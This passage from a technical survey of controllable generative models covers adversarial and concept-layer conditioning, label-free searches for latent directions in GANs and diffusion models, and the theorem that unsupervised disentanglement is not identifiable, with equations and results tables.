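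A large weight $\lambda$ strips too much from the code and blurs the image, while a small one leaves the control weak. Lample and colleagues raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 0.0001 over 500,000 training steps, and describe this schedule as critical. When they reversed the smile attribute, human raters saw the requested expression in 97.1% of the images. But raters took only 31.4% of those images for real photographs, compared with 75.2% when the model rebuilt a face without changing it. When the attribute was an open or closed mouth, raters saw the requested change in only 66.2% of the images but took 79.0% for real photographs.

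Klys and colleagues addressed a further limitation. A yes-or-no label for glasses gives the user one switch, although glasses come in many styles. Their Conditional Subspace VAE reserves a two-dimensional space for each label, and the user can pick different points in it to get different glasses. Everything else belongs in $z$. To keep the label out of $z$, training minimises the mutual information

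$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z).$$

The data fix $H(Y)$, so the method has to raise $H(Y|Z)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once $z$ is known. It estimates $H(Y|Z)$ with a classifier trained to predict $y$ from $z$, which makes this method adversarial too.

The comparison tests the adversarial penalty separately from the extra latent space. Each model changed the expression in images of faces, and a classifier then checked whether the result showed the requested one of seven expressions. It did in 63.0% of images from a plain conditional VAE, 62.3% from one with the penalty added, and 76.2% from the Conditional Subspace VAE. For glasses, the figures were 96.0%, 95.2% and 99.6%. The penalty alone did not improve accuracy here, probably because the KL term already had much of the same effect. The plain conditional VAE's scores also show that a decoder does not always ignore its condition.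 All these scores cover only the target property and do not measure side effects.

An adversarial penalty can leave information about the property in the latent codes even when the discriminator fails to detect it. A stronger discriminator trained from scratch on the finished codes might still detect it, and so might the decoder.

The other weakness is that a strict penalty can also remove unlabelled properties that are correlated with labelled ones. If a developer labels gender but not beards, for example, the penalty must remove information about beards from the code, because a code that reveals a beard also reveals gender. The decoder can then only guess from the gender label whether to include a beard, so a user who changes that label may unintentionally add or remove one. Labelling beards as well would solve this particular case.

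### DECAFS

Newer designs try to separate the named properties from each other as well as from the rest. *DECAFS* (Jain, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) does this for normalizing flows. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns each data point into a code of the same size and can be run backwards to turn the code back into the data point. Invertibility makes conditioning awkward, because the network would have to carry the condition through every layer and back.

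DECAFS leaves the flow unconditional and trains a second generator to produce codes for it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the flow on the data without giving it the properties as inputs, or load a pretrained one.
2. Train a generator that turns property values $c$ and random noise $\epsilon$ into a code. A discriminator compares these codes with the flow's codes for real data, and a predictor checks whether the properties can be recovered from them.
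3. To generate, choose $c$, draw $\epsilon$, compute the code and run the flow backwards.

The generator has a disentangled part and a coupled part. In the disentangled part, a separate small network turns each property value $c_i$ into a coordinate $t_i$, and the coordinates scale learned matrices $A_i$:

$$z_d = \exp\Big(\sum_i t_i A_i\Big).$$

This is a matrix exponential, a construction from Lie group theory, which describes continuous transformations such as rotations. Training penalises the difference $A_iA_j - A_jA_i$. When that difference is zero, the exponential splits into a product with one factor per property, and the factors can be applied in any order. The model includes the coupled part $z_c = g(c,\epsilon)$ because some properties are linked. For example, according to Jain and colleagues, a chemist generally can't reduce a drug's toxicity without affecting its biological activity.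 A final network combines $z_d$ and $z_c$.

On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, DECAFS scored a perfect 1.00 for DCI disentanglement and 0.78 for MIG, against at most 0.74 and 0.43 for the rival methods. These scores are less impressive than they look, because each $t_i$ depends on one property by construction, which makes a perfect DCI on these coordinates close to automatic. The comparison also favors DECAFS because most of the rivals, such as β-VAE and InfoGAN, had no labels. In the images, four of the five controls changed smoothly, while rotation showed slight unwanted variation. On handwritten digits, FID improved from 16.88 for the flow alone to 10.80, though a diffusion model reached 3.67.

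The tests on molecules are more informative because they measure the model's outputs. Jain and colleagues used three properties: QED, which scores how drug-like a molecule is; logP, which measures how it divides between oil and water; and the SA score, which runs from 1 (easy to synthesise) to 10 (hard). For ZINC, a dataset of 250,000 molecules, they used a pretrained flow, so DECAFS is close to a post hoc method there. Each cell below gives the mean and standard deviation of the property in the generated molecules.

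| Request | QED | logP | SA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 ± 0.13 | 2.37 ± 1.60 | 4.82 ± 1.18 |
| QED 0.5 | 0.49 ± 0.14 | 3.63 ± 1.65 | 3.60 ± 1.13 |
| QED 0.9 | 0.78 ± 0.09 | 2.77 ± 1.35 | 4.49 ± 1.04 |
| logP 1.5 | 0.60 ± 0.16 | 1.91 ± 1.68 | 4.45 ± 1.12 |
| logP 4.5 | 0.62 ± 0.13 | 4.68 ± 1.52 | 5.52 ± 1.02 |
| SA score 3 | 0.59 ± 0.14 | 3.70 ± 1.69 | 3.73 ± 1.36 |
| SA score 5 | 0.63 ± 0.14 | 2.34 ± 1.75 | 5.71 ± 1.02 |

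The means move towards the requested values, but individual molecules still vary widely. When the requested logP is 4.5, the spread is 1.52, only slightly less than the 1.60 with no request. SSVAE, an older VAE trained with property labels, produced a mean of 4.35 with a spread of 0.31.

In the table, raising the requested SA score from 3 to 5 lowers mean logP from 3.70 to 2.34, and raising QED from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers it from 3.63 to 2.77. These shifts seem too large to call minimal, as Jain and colleagues do. SSVAE showed a drop of the same size with QED, so part of this link probably comes from the chemistry or the dataset.

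Without its Lie-group part, DECAFS controlled logP more tightly, with spreads of about 0.3, but changing the QED target had little effect on QED. With targets of 0.7 for QED, 3 for logP and 3 for SA score set together, this version produced 0.52, 5.43 and 3.98, while the full model produced 0.68, 3.34 and 3.07. The Lie-group part seems to help most when a chemist specifies several properties at once, and to make control of a single property somewhat less precise.

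### The concept layer

*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) puts the named properties inside the generator instead of at its input. A concept layer computes a probability for each property, which a user can read or overwrite, and passes the result to the rest of the network. In a VAE, this layer comes first in the decoder. In a GAN, its output is the generator's input, and in a diffusion model, it follows the middle block of the denoising network.

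Let $h$ be the vector of activations that enters the layer. For each property $i$, such as smiling, the layer works as follows:

1. It computes two embeddings (vectors) from $h$: $e_i^+$ for "smiling" and $e_i^-$ for "not smiling".
2. A small network takes both embeddings and predicts the probability $\hat c_i$ that the property is present.
3. The layer mixes the embeddings in proportion to that probability:

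$$e_i = \hat c_i\, e_i^+ + (1-\hat c_i)\, e_i^-.$$

No list of properties describes a face completely, so the layer also computes an embedding $u$, called the unknown channel, for everything the named properties leave out, such as the background. The later layers receive $e_1, \dots, e_k$ and $u$ side by side. When Ismail and colleagues removed the unknown channel, image quality fell sharply.

Training minimises

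$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{con}} + \beta L_{\text{orth}}.$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for the VAE, GAN or diffusion model. $L_{\text{con}}$ is the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and the labels, which is large when a prediction is confident and wrong. $L_{\text{orth}}$ is meant to keep the named properties out of the unknown channel. For each example it is the average size of the cosine similarity between the embeddings and $u$:

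$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left|\frac{e_i\cdot u}{\|e_i\|\,\|u\|}\right|,$$

summed over the examples in a training batch. It is zero when $u$ is at right angles to every embedding.

An intervention replaces $\hat c_i$ with a value $\bar c_i$ that the user chooses. Suppose that for an unsmiling face the layer computes $e^+ = (2,0)$, $e^- = (0,1)$ and $\hat c = 0.1$. The later layers would receive

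$$e = 0.1\,(2,0) + 0.9\,(0,1) = (0.2,\ 0.9).$$

The user sets the probability to 1, and they receive $(2,0)$ instead. The other embeddings and $u$ stay as they were. In general an intervention changes the embedding by

$$(\bar c_i - \hat c_i)\,(e_i^+ - e_i^-).$$

If training leaves the two embeddings nearly equal, moving the probability from 0 to 1 has almost no effect. This can happen even when the concept loss is low, because that loss measures only how well the small network predicts the label from the pair of embeddings.

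For a continuous property such as size, Ismail and colleagues scale the values to between 0 and 1, use one embedding instead of two, and replace cross-entropy with squared error. Intervening then requires an additional encoder that turns the chosen value into an embedding. In their tests of control, which used yes-or-no properties, the concept layer mostly outperformed ordinary conditioning.

### Why right angles are not enough

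A cosine similarity of zero does not mean that the unknown channel is free of the property. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a smiling face and $-1$ for any other, and suppose that training produces

$$e = (s, 0), \qquad u = (0, s).$$

The two vectors are at right angles for every face, so $L_{\text{orth}}$ is zero, but the smile can still be predicted perfectly from $u$. If a user changes $e$ from $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$, the later layers still receive $u = (0,-1)$, which indicates an unsmiling face. The training data never included this contradiction, and the output may well follow $u$.

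Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors within one example, while leakage depends on whether the vectors vary together across examples. The penalty can also penalize vectors when there is no leakage. If $e = (1,a)$ and $u = (1,b)$, with $a$ and $b$ independent, the vectors share no information but are seldom at right angles.

A better check is to train a new probe on $u$ and see whether it can predict the smile. High accuracy shows that information about the smile has leaked into $u$, but only a test on outputs can show whether the later layers use it.

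Information can bypass the control in two other ways. Both $e^+$ and $e^-$ come from $h$, so the "smiling" embedding of an unsmiling face may still contain traces of the face's original expression. The denoising networks are also usually U-Nets, whose skip connections bypass the middle block. Unless the developer removes these connections, a property can reach the output without passing through the concept layer. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge leakage as a limitation of their method.

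*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also penalises cosine similarity, without using property labels. Its model generates by moving a code along a velocity. At each location of the image's latent grid, the model divides the velocity among several factors, in shares that add up to one. Training penalises the squared cosine similarity between the factors' parts of the velocity. Since no share is negative, the penalty reaches zero only if the factors act at different locations. That suits factors such as the object and the background, but not an object's colour and shape, which occupy the same place.

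### How these controls fail

It is easy to miss that a model is ignoring its condition when the request agrees with the code, because the output can match the request anyway. Lample and colleagues compared their editor with an older conditional GAN that has an encoder attached. When the older model rebuilt faces with their true attributes, raters judged the smile correctly in 91.7% of cases. When the team reversed the smile attribute, raters saw the requested expression in only 9.9%. The first test alone would not have shown that the control hardly worked. A developer can check for this by holding the code and the starting noise fixed, requesting a value that conflicts with the original, and measuring the output.

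Correlated properties cause a different failure, in which a control changes its intended property but also changes others. *CoInD* (2025) finds that in conditional diffusion models, the more the attributes depended on each other in the training data, the more they did so in the trained model. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which rewards only a good fit to the data. For example, if large galaxies in a survey are nearly always bright, a model can fit the survey well by making every large galaxy bright.

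This matters especially when a user combines controls that the model applies separately. A common recipe adds one guidance term per property:

$$s = s_u + w_1(s_{c_1} - s_u) + w_2(s_{c_2} - s_u).$$

Adding separately conditioned scores, with both weights at 1, gives the correct score for the combined request at a given noise level only if the properties are independent once the noisy image is known. *CoInD* finds that trained models violate this condition, and that adding the scores works less well than conditioning on all the properties together. A side-effect matrix will show the problem if it includes the linked property.

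Combinations absent from training are harder still. In the *CoInD* experiments, models trained on every combination of attributes produced the requested ones accurately, even when some combinations were more common than others, but models trained on only some combinations struggled with the rest. In *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025), a model whose training data included blond men but no blond women produced faces with beards when prompted for blond women. Both papers propose adding a training term that enforces the missing independence between attributes. Collecting even a few examples of each combination may be simpler where possible. An average over all requests can hide this failure, so each combination needs its own score.

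Random labelling errors are visible early, at least when they are severe. When Ismail and colleagues trained concept-layer models on randomly assigned labels, the accuracy of the concept predictions on held-out data never rose above chance. Consistent errors are more dangerous because a network can learn them. When the team swapped the labels for two painters, Van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade, an intervention for one produced the style of the other. When they labelled images of full cups as "empty", a request for an empty cup produced a full one. Validation labels with the same errors would not expose either fault, but a person looking at the outputs would notice it.

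Many projects use pseudo-labels, which are assigned by a model instead of a person and can contain consistent errors. Klys and colleagues had expression labels for about 4,000 faces, trained a classifier on them and applied it to the rest of the collection. They kept only labels with a predicted probability of at least 0.9, which gave them about 60,000 labelled images. This threshold keeps any wrong labels that the classifier rated as highly probable. It also discards faint or ambiguous expressions, which a user would want for the middle settings of a control.

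The concept layer somewhat reduces the need for labels. Unlabelled examples can still contribute to $L_{\text{task}}$ and $L_{\text{orth}}$, and Ismail and colleagues used labels for about 20% of a face dataset and got as much control as with a fully labelled one.

Adding a property later still requires more training. A new property changes the decoder's input in a conditional VAE and requires new discriminator outputs in a Fader Network. In a concept layer, it requires new embeddings and later layers that respond to them. A developer may be able to fine-tune the old model instead of starting again, but must then retest all the old controls, since their side effects may have changed. DECAFS reduces the retraining, because a new property requires a new code generator but can leave the flow unchanged. Its models took about four hours on average to train on a single graphics processor, although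 they are far smaller than a commercial image generator.

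## Recovering axes from a trained model without labels

A developer can also leave the generator as it is and search it for directions that already change the output in a useful way. Without labels, nearly every such search follows the same procedure:

1. Take a finished generator and choose a space to search, such as its latent codes, the activations of one layer or the embedding of a text prompt.
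2. Compute candidate directions with a rule that does not mention any property.
3. Move several codes along each direction, $z' = z + \alpha n$, and look at the outputs.
4. Keep the directions that make a recognisable change, and name them.

The methods differ mainly in how they find candidate directions. No program can calculate whether a direction is meaningful to people, so each method uses a substitute, such as how much the output changes.

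### Directions of greatest variation

GANSpace looks for the directions along which a generator's internal variables vary most. This doesn't work on the raw codes $z$ of an ordinary GAN, because their distribution has the same spread in every direction. StyleGAN models have a small network that converts $z$ into a second code $w$, whose spread differs by direction. Härkönen and colleagues sampled a million $w$ codes and applied PCA to them, which took about two minutes on a desktop computer.

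BigGAN has no $w$, so they applied PCA to the activations of an early layer and then translated each component back into the latent space. If $x_j$ is the position of sample $j$ along a component and $z_j$ is its latent code, the matching latent direction is

$$u = \arg\min_u \sum_j \|u\,x_j - z_j\|^2.$$

The leading components capture large changes in layout. In a StyleGAN2 model of cats, fixing the first eight coordinates and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant while the cat's appearance varied. Fixing eight random directions instead had no such effect.

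Many components still mix several properties. For example, the second component of the face model rotates the head and also changes apparent gender. StyleGAN feeds $w$ into every layer, so a user can apply a shift to only some of them. Applying this component to only the first three layers rotates the head with much less change to other properties. Even with such restrictions, rotating a dog often opens its mouth, and a "wrinkles" edit that ages adults has no significant effect on a child's face.

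A coordinate can affect both pose and gender even when it is almost independent of all the others. Each coordinate has an entropy of 6.9 to 8.7 bits, and any two share at most 0.3 bits of information, so the mixing is not due to a strong statistical link between them. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, also found that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled. They got cleaner edits by replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for coordinates that are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated.

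SeFa, short for Semantic Factorization, needs no samples at all. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, start from the generator's first layer, which computes $y = Az + b$. Moving the code by $\alpha n$ adds $\alpha A n$ to $y$, whatever the starting code. If $An = 0$, the move does nothing, so they look for the directions of length 1 that make

$$\|An\|^2 = n^\top A^\top A\, n$$

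as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero under the length constraint gives $A^\top A\,n = \lambda n$. The candidates are therefore the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the squared size of the change in $y$. The calculation takes less than a second per model.

*OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the generator's weights, whereas GANSpace is PCA on its codes. The two methods give the same directions for a linear layer with weight matrix $A$ that receives standard normal codes. The layer's output $y$ has covariance $AA^\top$. If $v$ is a principal component with variance $\lambda$, the GANSpace regression gives $u = A^\top v/\lambda$, which is an eigenvector of $A^\top A$ and therefore a SeFa direction. The methods can differ on StyleGAN, because GANSpace uses the uneven spread of the $w$ codes and SeFa ignores it. Shen and Zhou asked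 people which method changed a given attribute of StyleGAN faces more adequately, and 59% of the answers favoured SeFa.

Both methods favour large changes and can miss small ones. Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN, which uses labels after training, by moving 2,000 faces along each direction and scoring the results with an attribute predictor. SeFa's pose direction changed the pose score by 0.51, almost as much as InterFaceGAN's 0.53. But its gender direction also raised the age score by 0.46, compared with 0.20 for InterFaceGAN's. SeFa found no direction for eyeglasses in this model, which Shen and Zhou attribute to the small amount of variation glasses cause. An astronomer interested in faint spiral arms could easily have the same problem.

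### Directions that a second network can tell apart

A different rule asks for directions whose effects are easy to distinguish. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, learn $K$ directions $d_1,\dots,d_K$ together with a network called the reconstructor. Each training step draws a code $z$, a direction number $k$ and a shift $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6. The generator, which stays fixed, produces one image from $z$ and another from $z + \varepsilon d_k$. The reconstructor receives both images and estimates which direction and shift separate them. Training adjusts the directions and the reconstructor to minimise

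$$L = L_{\text{cl}}(k,\hat k) + \lambda\,|\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon|,$$

where $L_{\text{cl}}$ is the cross-entropy for the direction number and $\lambda$ is 0.25. If two directions both changed hair colour and pose in the same way, the reconstructor would confuse them, so training pushes them apart.

This objective has a degenerate solution, in which a very long shift turns every face into nearly the same image. Such a shift is easy to recognise but useless as a control. Voynov and Babenko therefore fix the length of each direction at 1, and the term for $\varepsilon$ discourages the remaining degenerate cases. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) uses this method because the directions don't have to be at right angles.

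Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision judged the results. They counted a direction as interpretable if it worked consistently across images and changed a single factor that was easy to interpret. The percentages under the first three headings below are averages over judges and directions.

| Generator | Random directions | Original coordinate axes | Learned directions | Reconstructor accuracy, learned directions |
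|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6% | 0% | 47% | 88% |
| Anime faces | 0% | 0% | 26% | 99% |
| Celebrity faces | 29% | 22% | 30% | 90% |
| BigGAN | 19% | 66% | 69% | 85% |

On anime faces, the reconstructor identified the direction 99% of the time, but the judges found only about a quarter of the directions interpretable. Being easy to tell apart is evidently a poor sign that directions are meaningful, because a network can learn to distinguish two directions that mix the same three properties in different proportions. On celebrity faces, the learned directions were hardly better than random ones.

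The method found a BigGAN direction, not specified in advance, that turns the background white and leaves the main object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it to make training data for a network that locates the main object in a photograph. The network was competitive with others trained with the same amount of supervision.

A developer can search for a property without labels when a program can apply the desired change to an image. Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, shift or enlarge a generated image by a known amount and search for the latent code that best reproduces the result. They use many such examples to fit a direction $u$ and a curve $g$ so that $g(\langle z,u\rangle)$ gives the object's position or size. The curve calibrates the control, which other post hoc controls lack. They measured position and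 size in the outputs for ten BigGAN categories and found that they could control both fairly precisely. The approach suits position, size and brightness better than smiling, because no simple program can add a smile to a photograph of a person.

### Turning an ordinary GAN into a disentangled encoder

These searches produce separate controls. In 2021, Khrulkov and colleagues used them to build a complete disentangled representation, one that also assigns codes to real images, and tested it against models trained to disentangle. Their procedure has three steps:

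1. Train an ordinary StyleGAN2 on the dataset.
2. Find $k$ directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and place them side by side in a matrix $N$. The product $wN$ then lists a code's position along each direction. This amounts to rotating the latent space and keeping $k$ coordinates.
3. Generate 500,000 images from known codes $w_i$, and train an encoder $E$ to predict the new coordinates from the image by minimising $\|E(G(w_i)) - w_iN\|^2$.

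The encoder can then process real photographs, although it was trained only on synthetic ones. The experiments used $k = 10$ and compared directions from GANSpace, SeFa, the method of Voynov and Babenko, and DeepSpectral, which was introduced in the same paper. DeepSpectral extends SeFa to deeper layers. It takes the Jacobian of a layer, the matrix of how each activation responds to a small change in each latent variable, and uses the directions that change the layer's activations most.

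The four datasets contain images with known factors: Cars3D (3 factors), 3D Shapes (6), MPI3D (7) and Isaac3D (9). For each of the first three, the team trained eight GANs with different random seeds and ran every search with five more seeds. For Isaac3D, they trained one GAN. The table gives the mean mutual information gap, where a perfect score is 1.

| Directions from | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D | Isaac3D |
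|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.190 |
| SeFa | 0.137 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.448 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.098 | 0.398 | 0.155 | 0.352 |
| Voynov and Babenko | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.073 | 0.140 |

For comparison, the team took scores for disentangling VAEs from the large study by Locatello and colleagues, estimating most of them from its published plots. On average, the post hoc methods matched or beat most of the VAEs, and their scores often varied less between random seeds. On Isaac3D, SeFa also beat InfoStyleGAN, a StyleGAN trained with an InfoGAN-style objective, which scored 0.328 and 0.404 at two model sizes. That comparison is less reliable because it uses only one ordinary GAN.

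Khrulkov and colleagues also measured modularity, which is high when each latent variable depends on only one factor, and again got results competitive with the VAEs. They tested the representation on two other tasks. In visual puzzles that require completing a grid of images, networks using codes from SeFa directions mostly exceeded 95% accuracy. In a test of whether predictions change with a sensitive factor, the VAEs did slightly better on 3D Shapes and slightly worse on Cars3D.

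The study shows that a model can get an ordinary disentanglement score without being trained for disentanglement. But ordinary scores were low, and no search method was best on every dataset. On Isaac3D, scores ranged from 0.140 to 0.448 depending on the method. The team presents the lack of settings such as β as a main advantage, but someone without labels would not know which search method to choose. In addition, the mutual information gap evaluates the new encoder, so it does not show how cleanly the generator responds to each control.

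Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for general image generation, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest. The search methods carried over to diffusion models more easily.

### Searching diffusion models

Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that compresses the noisy image to a small set of activations in the middle and then expands it again. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* applies PCA to these middle activations at every denoising step. In a model of celebrity faces, the resulting directions mostly changed the whole image, for example by altering pose or gender, and the only local change was a smile.

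To find smaller changes, the same paper examines one image at a time. It computes the Jacobian of the network's noise estimate with respect to the middle activations, and takes the directions that change the estimate most. These included directions for closing the eyes and for raising the eyebrows, and they had similar effects when applied to other faces. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) applies a similar decomposition to the first half of the U-Net and obtains directions in the noisy image itself.

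Swapping the middle layer's activations between two generated portraits exchanged features such as gender but left the backgrounds in place. A search confined to this layer is therefore unlikely to find a good control for the background.

Text-to-image models raise a different problem, since the interesting variations depend on the prompt. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, break down the variety that a model produces for one prompt, such as "picture of a monster":

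1. Generate about 5,000 images from the prompt with different starting noise.
2. Convert them into embeddings with CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions.
3. Apply PCA to the embeddings, which gives components $v_1, v_2, \dots$
4. For each component, train a low-rank adapter, a small addition to the generator's weights. If $\phi$ is the CLIP embedding, $x$ the original image and $x_i'$ the image with adapter $i$ attached, training minimises $1 - \cos\big(\phi(x_i') - \phi(x),\, v_i\big)$.
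5. Show pairs of images with and without the change to a language model, and ask it to name the difference.

The original weights stay fixed, and the user can scale each adapter like a slider. Training 64 sliders took under two hours on one graphics processor. Gandikota and colleagues worked mainly with SDXL-DMD, a fast version of the image generator SDXL that produces less varied images. Participants in their user study judged images made with three random sliders more diverse than the fast model's own images in 72.4% of comparisons, and more useful in 66.0%.

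They also decomposed the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" and compared the results with images in the styles of 4,388 artists from a list enthusiasts had compiled by hand. By FID, ten automatically found directions matched this collection as closely as 64 sliders the team had trained on named styles.

These tests measure variety, which a set of sliders can increase even if every slider changes several properties at once. The components are at right angles in CLIP's embedding space, but one component can still contain both age and clothing if the two vary together in the embeddings.

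The choice of encoder also affects the controls. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced CLIP with FaceNet, a face-recognition network, they obtained finer controls for facial appearance and age. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) objects that CLIP's axes come from a model other than the generator. Such axes can leave out variations that CLIP represents poorly and include some that the generator cannot produce.

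### Sparse autoencoders

PCA can return no more directions than the space has dimensions, and it forces them to be at right angles. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has neither restriction. It learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of only a few of them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, give the standard form. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, an encoder computes $m$ feature values $h$, where $m$ is usually larger than $d$, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

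$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat x = W_D h + b_D.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|.$$

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises using many features or giving them large values. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature.

To see the effect of the penalty, suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and the activation is $(3,4)$. The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two directions with values 3 and 4, or from the third alone with value 5. The penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first option and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the single feature. If $(0.6,0.8)$ corresponds to a recognisable property, the SAE has found a direction for it that lies between the coordinate axes.

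A common variant, the Top-K SAE, keeps the $K$ largest feature values and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features directly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained these SAEs with about 16,000 features on language models. They measured how much of the activations' variation the reconstruction retained, and how much the model's prediction error changed when they substituted $\hat x$ for $x$. To name a feature, they had one language model describe the text that activates it and a second predict from the description which new passages would activate it. Developers can use a feature to steer text by adding its direction to the activations.

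The sparsity penalty is another proxy for meaning. It favours a compact description of the activations, but the parts of that description may not correspond to properties that people would name.

Skierś and colleagues apply both PCA and SAEs to image generation. They derive the directions from the generator's response to the prompt instead of from CLIP embeddings of finished images, although their main generator, SDXL, encodes its prompts with CLIP. They generate two images from the same prompt, such as "A picture of a cat", and add heavy noise to one. The diffusion model predicts the clean image from the noisy one. They use backpropagation to find how the embedding of "cat" would have to change to bring this prediction closer to the other image. They collect 10,000 such changes and decompose them into directions.

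They also tested the search on a small model whose true factors of variation they knew. It drew squares that varied only in colour, triangles that also varied in size, and circles that varied in position as well. The recovered directions covered 94% to 97% of the true space of variation for each shape, but for circles, a sizeable part of the recovered space lay outside the true one. This is good evidence that the search finds the right space, but it does not test the individual axes. Rotating the recovered axes within that space would leave the scores unchanged, even if every axis then mixed colour with size. Theorems also limit how far any label-free rule can identify the right axes.

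On SDXL-DMD, adding three random SAE directions brought the images closer to those of the full SDXL than SliderSpace did for all five concepts tested. The FID for dogs was 25.1 with SAE directions and 38.3 with SliderSpace, and for cats it was 19.9 and 21.7. The PCA version did worse than SliderSpace on cats and people, so the decomposition matters as well as the source of the directions. The method takes a lot of compute because every candidate requires backpropagation through the generator, and Skierś and colleagues acknowledge that some directions have no clear interpretation.

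### What the user still has to supply

These methods are attractive mainly because they need neither labelled examples nor a new generator, though they also turn up unexpected controls such as background removal. The developer can start from the best model available, and its images keep their full quality while the controls are at zero. Large shifts still degrade the images. In GANSpace, roughly the first ten components give realistic images only within about two standard deviations of the starting point, while a later component that controls the roundness of a face works up to about twenty.

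The user has to choose a search method, a layer or encoder, and the number of directions to look for. Looking for more directions can yield many more interpretable ones. Voynov and Babenko's judges found about 5 interpretable directions in a set of 15 for BigGAN, and about 83 in a set of 120. Larger sets often contain duplicates, though, so the number of distinct controls grows more slowly.

Selecting the useful directions is still manual work, as a recent application shows. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) studied which images vision-language models associate with words such as "trustworthy". They changed one slider at a time and asked the model which of two images fitted the word better. A slider that altered both age and expression would have made the answers hard to interpret.

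Earlier studies of this kind, with human participants, used StyleGAN with GANSpace. Cherep and colleagues instead chose SliderSpace on the newer generator FLUX, because many GANSpace directions remain entangled and FLUX makes more realistic images. They trained 64 candidate sliders for each of four subjects, including faces and art. For each subject, they picked by hand ten sliders with recognisable effects that suited the question, and an automated procedure labelled them.

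Searching for axes without labels is less useful to someone who needs a particular property than to someone who can choose from whatever the search finds. If no candidate axis controls the needed property, the user can try another layer, encoder or search method, but may still not find one that does.

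## Why a recovered axis need not be the domain's axis

A label-free search can miss the property a user needs even when the generator varies that property well, because many sets of axes can account for the same data. Latent factors are identifiable when the data and stated assumptions leave only one possible set of factors, up to order and scale. They are not identifiable if the generator can be any neural network and there are no further assumptions.

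### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for statistically independent factors. Suppose a generator $g$ turns two or more independent continuous factors $z$ into data, $x = g(z)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ with these two properties:

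- $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$.
- Almost everywhere, changing any one entry of $z$ changes every entry of $f(z)$.

The mixed factors $\hat z = f(z)$ have their own generator, $\hat g(\hat z) = g(f^{-1}(\hat z))$, which produces the same data with the same probabilities. The data therefore cannot show whether $z$ or $\hat z$ is the true set of factors.

The proof is short for two independent factors that each follow a standard normal distribution. Let $z_1$ be a galaxy's size and $z_2$ its brightness, both on standardised scales, and suppose for now that they are unrelated. Their joint density is

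$$p(z_1,z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves distances and areas, so it leaves this density unchanged. Rotating by 45 degrees gives

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2},$$

and these are again two independent standard normal variables. Solving for the original factors gives

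$$z_1 = \frac{\hat z_1-\hat z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\hat z_1+\hat z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Moving one unit along $\hat z_1$ raises both size and brightness by $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. Moving one unit along $\hat z_2$ raises brightness and lowers size by the same amount. A model that learned $\hat z$ would fit the galaxies perfectly, but each of its controls would change both properties. Other angles work too, so there are infinitely many such functions.

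The result also holds for factors that are not normally distributed. Locatello and colleagues convert each factor to a standard normal variable, rotate the converted variables, and convert back. For example, suppose two factors are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and both start at 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, raising one mixed factor from 0.5 to 0.84 moves both true factors from 0.5 to 0.76.

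The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but real images come from a particular process, so a learning method can still succeed if its built-in assumptions happen to suit that process. The same is true of searching a finished model for axes. The generator learned only from the data, which fit $g$ and $\hat g$ equally well, so the search needs its own rule for choosing axes. A rule that favors directions with large effects, for example, assumes that larger changes matter more.

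### A definite answer that is still wrong

Size and brightness are usually related, since larger galaxies tend to be brighter. Suppose that both have a variance of 1 and that their correlation is 0.6. Their covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

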